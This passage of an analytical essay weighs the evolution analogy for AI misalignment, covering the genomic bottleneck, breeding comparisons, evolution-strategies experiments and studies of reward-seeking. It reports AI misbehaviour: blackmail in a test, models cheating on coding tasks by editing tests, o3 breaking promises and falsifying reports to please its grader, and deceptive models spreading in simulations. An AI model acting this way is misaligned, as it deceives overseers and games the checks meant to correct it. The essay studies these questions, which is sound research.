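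*AGI Ruin* raises a more serious objection to relying on test cases. Developers can't safely test an AI in the most important situation, where it really could overpower the people in charge of it. They can stage imitations of that situation, but Yudkowsky expects corrections learned from them to fail in a much more capable system.

To draw a strong warning from human motives, MIRI writers would have to show that AI training leaves the intended goal and its substitutes linked in the same way, and that the link breaks only when it is too late to correct. Population figures and birth rates can't establish either point. Their critics would have to show that developers can break the link early, and that motives which hold up in staged tests also hold up when the AI has real power. Neither human evolution before contraception nor dog breeding so far has tested that last claim.

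## Genomes and weights: whether the two processes shape minds in the same way

Human motives support a strong warning about AI only if training links an intended goal to its substitutes in much the same way natural selection did. That depends partly on what each process changes. Natural selection changes genomes, which shape an adult's desires only indirectly, while gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking.

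### From genes to desires

A person comes to like ice cream in four steps:

1. Selection makes some genes more common, including genes that put sweetness detectors on the tongue and connect them to reward circuits in the brain.
2. Those genes guide the growth of a baby's brain, which starts out knowing almost nothing about the world.
3. The child eats ice cream, the reward circuits respond, and the brain changes so that the child is more likely to look for ice cream again.
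4. After many such experiences, the adult loves ice cream.

Natural selection acts on minds only through genes, by favouring people whose genes made them slightly different learners. It can't weaken a particular taste in an adult's brain. AI training corrects the network's weights directly, and nothing like growth or childhood comes between the correction and the finished mind.

Pope sorts the parts of both systems into three levels:

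| What it does | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights (the network's parameters) |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of the network |

Natural selection searches over genomes, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and the outer part of the brain has over 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify an adult's knowledge and values in any detail, a limit called the genomic bottleneck.

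Pope thinks the usual contraception example leaves out these levels. It treats humans as a system trained on the savannah and then deployed in the modern world, but nobody alive today grew up on the savannah. Modern people and their distant ancestors started with similar brains and learned from different surroundings. Two learners with different upbringings will usually differ from each other more than one trained network's behaviour changes when it meets something unfamiliar. Pope concludes that the example makes trained systems look less predictable than they are.

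He is right that modern people didn't inherit a finished set of values from the savannah. They did inherit reward circuits, which now respond to things that didn't exist when selection shaped them. The example still shows old drives producing new behaviour, but it is poor evidence about how much a single trained mind will change when its situation does.

### What plays the part of evolution

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, denied that gradient descent would play the part of evolution. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason about almost anything, as people can.) He thought the comparison required three things. An automated outer search has to find the inner algorithm. The search has to do the real design work, so that people can't say how the result works. And the inner algorithm has to be able to think for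 itself after the search stops, as a person can work out the answer to a hard question within their own lifetime.

Byrnes expected AGI to meet at most two of these conditions. In the comparison he prefers, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the engineers take the place of evolution.

One of Byrnes's reasons was historical. People who wanted flying machines studied birds and air rather than breeding machines over many generations. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes thought automated search was best for programs that need little computing power to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on a few simple principles.

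He also thought that a faithful imitation of evolution would take too long, because evolution starts each new brain from scratch. If a machine needed a month to learn about the world before anyone could judge its design, ten years would allow only 120 consecutive trials. That is enough to tune a few settings, but far too few to design a mind.

Byrnes considered his argument weakest in the case where training produces a model that already knows a great deal and can then extend its knowledge by itself. He doubted this would happen, because a model that starts out knowing the answers has little reason to learn how to work them out. Developers would also have to solve the problem of learning twice, once in the training algorithm and again inside the model. But he accepted that if training did produce such a model, "the evolution analogy would plausibly be OK after all".

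By late 2026, language models have come much closer to this case than he expected. They learn an enormous amount from text and can then work through unfamiliar problems at length while their parameters stay fixed. Developers have also got models to work things out by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers they couldn't have memorised.

Buckman had suggested a comparison that fits this behaviour. He matched gradient descent with evolution, and human learning with in-context learning, which is what a model picks up from the text in front of it without any change to its parameters. That leaves three rival comparisons:

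| | Evolution corresponds to | A person's thinking and learning correspond to |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Gradient descent | What the trained model does |
| Byrnes | Engineers writing code | Gradient descent |
| Buckman | Gradient descent | In-context learning |

None of these comparisons fits completely, because gradient descent does two jobs that biology keeps separate. It produces methods of reasoning that no engineer wrote, as evolution did, and it also fills the model with knowledge and habits, as childhood does. Byrnes's concession therefore helps the missed-target argument less than it may seem to. Because of the genomic bottleneck, a newborn brain starts with almost no knowledge, while a language model finishes training with more than any person has.

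### Learning from reward

If gradient descent resembles the learning people do in childhood, it makes sense to look at how people acquire values during their lives. Pope argued this in 2022, pointing out that human learning and AI training both change a large network directly, and that both involve far more adjustable parts than a genome has. There is also far more evidence about how people learn than about how they evolved. Humans evolved once, under conditions nobody can now observe, but billions of people have each learned their values from different experiences, and researchers can study them as they learn.

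He thought expectations about an AI's values should rest roughly 60% on human learning, 4% on evolution, and 36% on everything else, including economics and results from machine learning. He later wrote that machine learning deserved a much larger share.

Human learning gives more reason for hope. People tend to value the kinds of things they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and gaining a lot of power wouldn't change that. Pope doesn't think people value reward itself. If a button would give you the greatest possible pleasure but kill a member of your family, you almost certainly wouldn't press it. You would forgo the reward because you care about the things that past rewards taught you to value.

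On this view, people like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding. The lesson for developers is the fairly ordinary one that they should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope admits this is harder than it sounds, since developers often train a second network to give out the rewards, and nobody knows exactly what that network will reward.

One of Pope's readers imagined a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up in human society and takes chemistry lessons. The reader thought Pope's percentages implied that the snake would end up mostly sharing human values. Pope replied that it probably wouldn't, because its brain would reward different things. His percentages were about where to look for evidence, and he had never claimed that upbringing supplies 60% of anyone's values.

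Human learning produces human values only when it starts from human reward circuits, and nobody knows how to write those circuits down. Developers choose an AI's rewards, so their choices matter about as much as the way evolution shaped human reward circuits.

A contributor to a LessWrong discussion about what the evolution comparison predicts used a thought experiment to show how much could still go wrong even if a designer had foresight and chose every reward herself. In it, a designer called Ev builds the first humans and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a good learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for sugar. She tests them on the savannah, fixes some faults and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she comes back, she is surprised to find people drinking cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and taking drugs to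 suppress the appetite she gave them.

In this story, the surprises come from leaving people alone for a long time while they invent new things, and the genome plays no part. If Ev had come back every few years to adjust the rewards, she could have corrected many of the surprises. So the comparison with lifetime learning removes the bottleneck as a reason for pessimism, but it keeps the concern that an AI may someday act for a long time without correction.

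The discussion began with a complaint that the evolution comparison predicts nothing about AI except doom. For example, it can't be used to predict which of two training methods will work better. One defender replied that evolution suggests there is a best size for each training step, just as there is a best mutation rate. A critic pointed out that developers usually make the steps smaller as training goes on, and thought evolution had no equivalent. The defender then noticed that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, and suggested that someone clever could have predicted the shrinking steps, though nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had.

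Another participant defended a more limited use of the analogy, in which the human case draws attention to certain features of AI training. Once you have noticed them, you can stop thinking about evolution and think directly about AI. This seems the right way to use the analogy.

### What a genome could have encoded

*The evolution argument sucks* uses the bottleneck to object directly to the missed-target argument. Selection had to find a genome that would reliably grow into an adult who wanted something highly abstract, whatever happened to that person in life. The essay calls this "facially impossible". If no genome could have done it, selection's failure to find one is not evidence of how good selection is at instilling goals. AI developers would face a similar task only if they had to make an AI want the right things by choosing the network's architecture and a few training settings,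 without ever correcting what the network learned, and nobody develops AI that way.

The essay also disputes the goal attributed to evolution. MIRI writers sometimes describe it as making copies of DNA, and then observe that people don't care about the molecule. But if selection favoured copies of the molecule, cells would make spare ones, since this would take hardly any energy. Human red blood cells instead discard their nuclei, including the DNA. Selection favours the spread of inherited traits, and many people do want children who take after them.

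Hubinger and colleagues had made part of this argument in 2019, although they used evolution as a warning. A desire for food can be simple to specify, because food has an immediate effect on the senses. Nothing that early humans saw or felt could have revealed that DNA exists, so a desire for genetic fitness would have needed an innate model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness. Pope adds that selection needs variation. If no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, none could have valued it slightly more than the others did, so selection could not have favoured valuing it.

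"Impossible" is still too strong a claim about abstract goals in general. Selection gave people a powerful desire for status, an abstract concept that looks different in a hunting band and in a university. People recognise status only after learning how their own society works, yet a small genome somehow makes them care about it. Genetic fitness differed from status because nobody could learn the concept.

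That explanation doesn't cover grandchildren. Everyone could understand what grandchildren are, but most people don't want them above all else. The commenter who pointed this out considered four possible reasons. Planning for grandchildren might have taken too much thought, or more intelligence than early humans had. Selection might have been able to modify only the drives that already existed. The route from genes to wants might also have been too indirect for any small genetic change to strengthen that particular desire.

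The first three could also apply to AI. A model has limited time to think, may not yet be able to plan very far ahead, and probably builds new behaviour out of old. The fourth applies much less, because only one step separates a network's parameters from its thoughts, though there are more steps if the model reasons in writing or keeps learning while people use it. The commenter concluded that training will probably give AIs a collection of imperfect substitutes for the intended goal, perhaps a slightly better collection than humans got.

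The bottleneck therefore makes the human case weaker evidence, though not worthless. Genetic fitness was an unusually hard goal to encode, so evolution's failure to instil it is a poor guide to easier goals. Language models can already give very good descriptions of many goals that developers care about. The essay comparing AI training to dog breeding points out that Claude can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness, which no dog or early human could have done.

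But a model can understand a goal without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that you don't need to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Training can't strengthen a motive based on a concept the model doesn't have, and Pope's argument about variation removes that obstacle. It doesn't show that training will strengthen the intended motive rather than others that produce the same behaviour.

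In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines natural selection continuing for a vast length of time among people who know all about genetics, while technology stays as it is now. It might produce people who value genetic fitness for itself, people who just want as many children as possible, or people who have some other long-term aim and spread their genes only to gain power for it. Carlsmith warns that the comparison is loose, partly because selection acts on genomes that build brains that learn values, and he suggests imagining selection on brains directly. Even then, all three kinds of people would have large families, so selecting for large families wouldn't easily distinguish between them.

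### What breeders can control

Pope's comparison, unlike the one with animal breeding, leaves out the fact that developers choose what to reward, as breeders do. People can't choose what their own brains reward, and brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating. Christiano drew only a tentative conclusion from breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022).

Christiano had given more detailed reasons in an earlier exchange about MIRI's views. Evolution was not directed at producing goals that would survive new conditions, so he compared it to training an AI with no effort to prevent its goals from failing there. He argued that developers can choose revealing test cases, including ones where the AI seems to be unsupervised, and can use one AI to supervise another that is only slightly more capable. They also may not need the AI they are training to care about anything very precise.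 He thought breeding an animal to be docile was much easier than breeding it to want some complicated outcome.

The breeding comparison implies that motives will follow the breeder's target fairly well in whatever the breeder monitors, that better supervision will improve results, and that problems will arise in whatever the breeder doesn't monitor. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist Doomimir gives two examples of such problems. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate each other's larvae, when they might have expected ones that laid fewer eggs. Farmers who kept the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

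Simplicia, the optimist, replies that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were rewarding. This is fair, since scoring hens against their neighbours rewards bullies, and scoring whole coops would remove the bullies' advantage. She also thinks AI developers are in a much better position than breeders. A breeder can only strengthen traits the animal already has, and nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. Developers can train a network on billions of examples of exactly what they want. She thinks human desires turned out so varied because selection gave so little guidance, rewarding success regardless of the motives behind it.

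A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, answered the breeding argument with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange, which looks like terrible camouflage to us, but deer can't easily tell orange from green. The color never made hunting harder, so selection didn't remove it. Similarly, developers will shape an AI only in the ways they know how to check. The staff member added that breeders start with an animal whose basic nature they know, whereas nobody knows what is going on inside a large network. Even with that knowledge, breeders have produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

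A critic objected that the example made almost any hidden trait seem equally likely. Networks seem to favour simple ways of fitting their training data, so training won't produce a random pick from everything that passes the tests. The outcome then depends on whether the simplest solution is the one developers wanted. The staff member thought this gave some reason for hope but didn't remove the problem.

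Two papers from 2026 model what happens if the tests are unreliable. One of them, *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treats AI models as a population that passes on training data and design features, in which the models that score best on safety tests spread. Under most of the simulated strategies, deceptive models with high scores but little true value took over. Only the combination of increasingly capable evaluators and continually adapting tests raised both scores and true value while reducing deception.

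*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that AIs will evolve both usefulness and deception if both help them reproduce. It suggests selecting on well-defined tasks that a computer can score without human judgement. That would help with arithmetic, but there is no such test for kindness. Both papers assume that deception can be advantageous, so neither shows how often it is in practice. They do show that choosing what to select for isn't enough if the breeder can't measure it.

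Breeding also assumes that the breeder stays in charge. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI that discusses domestication, accepts that AIs could become a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

Using dogs to reassure people about gradient descent has a further problem. Breeders made dogs friendly by selecting genomes, so dogs came through the same kind of bottleneck as humans did. If that bottleneck is part of what makes friendly behaviour sincere, dogs are no evidence about gradient descent, which doesn't have one.

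### Why people became kind

This is where MIRI's own argument about the genome begins. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent learns far more per step than natural selection, and conclude that this removes one of the reasons people turned out well. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Our ancestors did better if other people thought they were friendly and honest.
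2. A genome has no room for a full guide to when lying is safe, and people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to work it out.
3. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends, and selection strongly favours simple solutions.
4. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it is under much less pressure to find that solution.
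5. Conclusion: an AI that learns to look friendly is less likely than a human to be friendly.

They think this would be true even if AIs trained in a perfect copy of the human ancestral environment, which they don't expect anyone to make. They regard the difference in data as the more obvious problem, and they compare the way language models learn from text to being shut in a box and predicting conversations between aliens.

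The argument is part of a broader case that human kindness was a lucky result. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the supplement, traces friendship to our ancestors' need for allies and romantic love to their mating patterns. In humans, these feelings and family love blurred into a general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares think this happened because evolution took shortcuts when brains had reached a particular stage.

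Soares had made a similar case in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He argues that kindness evolved because it helped people form alliances, but that a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can read could also do this. He also thinks empathy may depend on people using the same mental machinery to understand others and themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain hurts. An AI might have nothing like this. Even if an AI did pick up some kindness, it might discard that kindness after reflecting on its conflicting aims.

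Yudkowsky and Soares strengthen the argument by remarking that natural selection can find deeper tricks than gradient descent, because a network's thinking is fairly shallow at each step. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four operations each, so it can do only around 500 operations in sequence before producing its next token. They make what they call a wild guess that language models in 2024 were mostly huge collections of shallow patterns, with some deeper structure. If that is right, a model could learn thousands of ways to sound kind without any single concern behind them. They also note that models can now think for longer by writing out their reasoning.

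The second premise looks weaker than the others. A genome doesn't need to contain a guide to lying, because a child can learn when lies succeed. Genes could have built a selfish person with a good memory, which is also a simple design. That design was presumably less successful because other people were good at noticing fakes, a point emphasised by the view Soares criticises in *Niceness is unnatural*. The bottleneck also can't be the main explanation, because every animal has one, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that male lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. A small genome may have helped make people sincere, but only in a species that also had close allies, long memories and a talent for detecting cheats.

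The fourth premise is right about capacity. Suppose that plain honesty takes 50 bits to specify, and each exception, such as "lie about this if nobody can check", takes another 10. A guide with 1,000 exceptions then takes

50 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,050 bits

If selection gains 5 bits per generation, it needs 10 generations to build plain honesty and 2,010 to build the full guide. A network that retains 2,000 bits from each batch of data could learn the whole guide in about five batches. These numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic.

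Having room for the exceptions doesn't mean a network will learn them, though. If training punishes every lie, the exceptions bring no benefit, and the simpler rule fits the data just as well. Pope doubts that gradient descent favours simple solutions any less than evolution would if both trained the same network, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it favours them to some extent. The extra room becomes dangerous when training rewards some lies, for instance because the people grading answers can't always spot them. A network can then learn exactly which lies get past the graders, whereas a genome might have had room only for a general tendency towards honesty. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the grading, which developers can improve.

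*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) draws the opposite practical conclusion from the same bottleneck and suggests recreating it. Each generation of simulated agents would start from a small amount of information, as an embryo does, and develop in environments that gradually become more complex. The proposal keeps gradient methods because they search large networks so well, and it aims to avoid errors that would seem alien to people. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to disappoint. They say that rerunning evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results, and that biologists probably haven't found all the causes of human values yet.

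### Whether both channels can be bad news

It can seem that no fact about the genome would reassure MIRI writers. They treat it as a warning that natural selection, which shaped minds through the limited information in the genome, failed to make people pursue genetic fitness. They are also worried that gradient descent can put much more information into a model's weights.

The two warnings don't contradict each other. The first is about whether a trained mind wants what its training rewarded, and the second is about whether it ends up wanting something we would like anyway. Humans didn't end up wanting what natural selection rewarded, but by good luck they did end up with kindness. A different process could easily produce the same kind of mismatch without the kindness, because a mind's wants can differ from what its training rewarded in many ways, and only a few of them look like human kindness.

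However, the second warning matters only if gradient descent also fails to produce the intended goals. If a wide channel lets developers instil the goals they want, they don't need luck. MIRI writers therefore need a further premise, that a wider channel doesn't prevent this failure. The human case can't support that premise, because evolution shaped humans through a narrow channel, the genome. The best support is the argument that different motives can do equally well in training, which holds however closely training controls the parameters. A preference for simple solutions might break the tie for or against the intended motive.

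Certain experimental results would cast doubt on each warning. To test the first, developers could train models on tasks where the intended goal and an easy substitute always go together, as sweetness and energy once did, and then separate them. If the models usually followed the intended goal, the human failure would look like a peculiarity of genomes. If they usually followed the substitute, the bottleneck could not be the main cause of the failure, because these models never had one.

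To test the second claim, developers could train two copies of a model on the same social tasks, adjusting every parameter in one copy and only a very small set of numbers in the other. They would then give both copies chances to gain by lying when nobody could check. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the copy with fewer adjustable numbers should lie less. If it lied just as often, or more, the small size of the genome would not be what made people sincere.

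Yudkowsky would probably not be reassured if a model passed either test, because he doubts that good behaviour in a staged situation will last once an AI has real power. This doubt is reasonable for any single model, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss the second experiment, which compares two models in the same staged situation.

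## Machine learning experiments: what direct tests add

Researchers can now test parts of the missed-target argument on trained networks, and some critics think such tests should replace the comparison with evolution altogether. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain about the chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that explains why AIs would be misaligned. It contains a long dialogue between two aliens and several scenes about an invented AI called Mink, but almost no research on real models. (The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, so they have a stake in the answer.)

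The book's online supplement lists some real incidents, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what you would expect from AIs with alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person, and also rare.

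Calling the behaviour human doesn't help much. People have done almost every kind of bad thing, so a theory of "human drives" can explain nearly any incident, which is the same fault the critics find in MIRI's theory. The missed-target argument requires only a difference between what developers wanted and what training produced, however alien or human the behaviour is. Sonnet's cheating meets that requirement because nobody at Anthropic wanted it.

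### Whether results on today's models carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why well-behaved models don't reassure them. They consider a chatbot's claim to be friendly "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because developers train the chatbot over and over until it makes that claim. They also expect a gap between the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and the time when it could, and they say ideas tested before the gap have to work after it on the first try.

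Barnett and colleagues compare the friendly chatbot to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They argue that although the cookies could be poisoned, nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot. But people trust their coworkers because they have a lifetime of experience with other humans, whose brains are much like their own, and nobody has comparable experience with AIs far more capable than people. If a friendly AI and a hostile one would both have learned to act friendly, the behaviour isn't evidence for either, and the answer depends on how likely each was to begin with. MIRI writers use evolution to argue that the friendly kind is unlikely. The critics are right that this argument relies heavily on one comparison.

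Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp gap between AIs that people can easily shut down and AIs that could take over the world. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world either. The book's supplement compares AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has ever raised a dragon, whereas developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

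Slow progress gives developers more chances to fix problems, as long as the problems appear while AIs are still weak enough to correct. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought the problems might not appear that early, since humans stopped having as many children as possible only after becoming highly capable. The commenter added that when researchers do provoke bad behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

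Some researchers find current models reassuring but are still worried. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic and was the lead author of the 2019 paper on inner misalignment, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would want, though he thought it was close. But he was very worried about future models.

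Much of the dispute is about training itself, such as whether a cruder search does worse and whether more training brings a model closer to what its developers want. Researchers can test both with existing models.

### Random search against gradient methods

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies, a training method that relies on random changes, on video games and simulated control tasks. It did about as well as standard reinforcement learning, which uses gradients, but needed more training samples. If random changes were a hopelessly poor way to improve a design, it should have done much worse. However, the method used populations of 10,000 for networks with at most a few million parameters, so it looked impractical for language models with billions.

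Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on language models anyway, with a population of only 30. Each round of training goes like this:

1. Make 30 copies of the model, and add a small random change to every parameter of each copy.
2. Have the copies answer training questions, and score the answers.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
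4. Move the original model towards the changes in the high-scoring copies and away from those in the low-scoring ones.

As a formula, this is

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × average of (Z × ε)

where ε is a copy's random change, Z is its rescaled score and α sets the step size. Suppose there are just two copies. One adds 1 to a parameter and gets a score of 1, while the other subtracts 1 and gets −1. Z × ε is 1 for both, so the parameter goes up by α.

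The main test was a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To get 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it could answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, the two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, which use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely.

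| Model (billions of parameters) | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

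Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run and used the same settings throughout for evolution strategies. All the methods had the same number of attempts at training questions. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of those attempts to match reinforcement learning. They also use less memory because they don't run backpropagation.

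This is surprising because random changes usually follow a gradient poorly. With 8 billion parameters, even the best combination of 30 random changes would have a cosine similarity with the gradient of only about 1/16,000. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method may work because fine-tuning a language model depends on relatively few directions of change. *Neural Thickets* (2026) similarly finds that many sets of parameters close to a trained model's do well on particular tasks, and that random guessing and checking can find them. Both results start from models that gradient descent had already trained on text, which was the harder part of the learning.

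The rival methods also had little of gradient descent's usual advantage, because reinforcement learning gets only one score for a whole answer, so the result doesn't suggest that anyone could evolve a language model from scratch. But it does suggest that blind search can be good at adapting an already capable system, a more favourable view than the slow-designer argument gives.

Evolution strategies resemble natural selection less than their name implies. In nature, only organisms that survive and reproduce pass on their genes. Here, the algorithm discards all 30 copies and uses every one of them to make a single new model, moving away from the changes in the worst copies. It changes the network directly, with no genome or childhood development in between, and the researchers choose what to reward. The experiment therefore compares random search with gradient methods but can't provide evidence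 about the genomic bottleneck.

A second experiment by Qiu and colleagues has more to do with goals. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, scoring only length. The ideal answer to "Name one primary color" might be "Red". GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered with a few nonsense symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Evolution strategies reached similar scores without a penalty and never produced such a model.

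Evolution strategies, which search by random changes, stayed closer to what the researchers wanted than the gradient method did. Qiu and colleagues think this is because evolution strategies reward a group of slightly different models, so a trick that works only with very particular parameters scores badly. They haven't tested this explanation, and the task was small. Still, the result means a developer can't assume that a gradient method will be more faithful to the intended goal.

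### Goals and substitutes in trained networks

The best-known example of a network that learned the wrong goal comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it ran to the right instead of going for the coin. Zech and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2018, when a network meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

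Both cases are like an ancestral world in which sweetness always meant energy. A substitute accompanied the goal during training, and the network learned the substitute. Gradient descent set every parameter of these networks directly, so a narrow genome can't be the only cause of such failures. This is better evidence for the weak version of the missed-target argument than the human case is, because it comes from the kind of training the argument is about.

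The CoinRun experiment doesn't show how often agents learn an unintended goal, since Langosco and colleagues trained theirs in a game where the coin was always at the end of the level. Developers can also deal with the problem by moving the coin around during training. The agent had no way of knowing what its trainers wanted, whereas a modern language model may know that very well and may also know a lot about how they grade its work.

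### Models that follow the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of an AI-controlled boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect points. The AI was reward hacking but had no concept of reward. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking, for example if it could cheat on a coding task but refrains because it believes the grader would probably notice.

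Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues got round this by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of made-up memos, news articles and academic papers in which the grader likes one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, likes the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they compared how often the two copies did some particular thing, A, instead of the alternative, B:

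gap = rate of A when the grader likes A and the leadership likes B − rate of A when the grader likes B and the leadership likes A

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the leadership, and about zero if it ignores both. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

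They checked the method on three models, each trained to please one of the grader, the leadership or users. It correctly identified the grader and leadership models in nearly every comparison. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and the training was too weak to reverse it.

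They then applied the method to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, using four versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The preferences were about trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If the later versions had just been better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The grader's gap clearly increased in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

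Another experiment was about honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, it was the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
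|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching from the second belief to the first roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late one. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern.

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. After it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had also learned that the leadership preferred a finished task. Its honesty seems to have depended mostly on what it thought the grader rewarded.

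Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained with rewards for passing coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one question of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the trained version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned this cheating method, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

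These results have serious limits. The increase during training was measured in a single run of one model, without the safety training that developers normally add. Most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that if the method found nothing in a new model, they wouldn't know whether the model or the documents were responsible.

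That problem came up when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not replicate. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have worked on it. Either way, it is too early to treat reward-seeking as a general result of reinforcement learning.

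Other companies' models and newer models show some signs of it. As Højmark and colleagues recount, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model's cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that type of evaluation.

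### Why reward-seeking might spread

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have asked which pressures in training make a trait more common, much as a population geneticist might ask about a gene. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents their mathematical framework for measuring those pressures. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

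For example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among different kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn a reward in at most 100 rounds if there are 10 kinds, but in at most 10 rounds if there are 100 kinds. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000 rounds in either case. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

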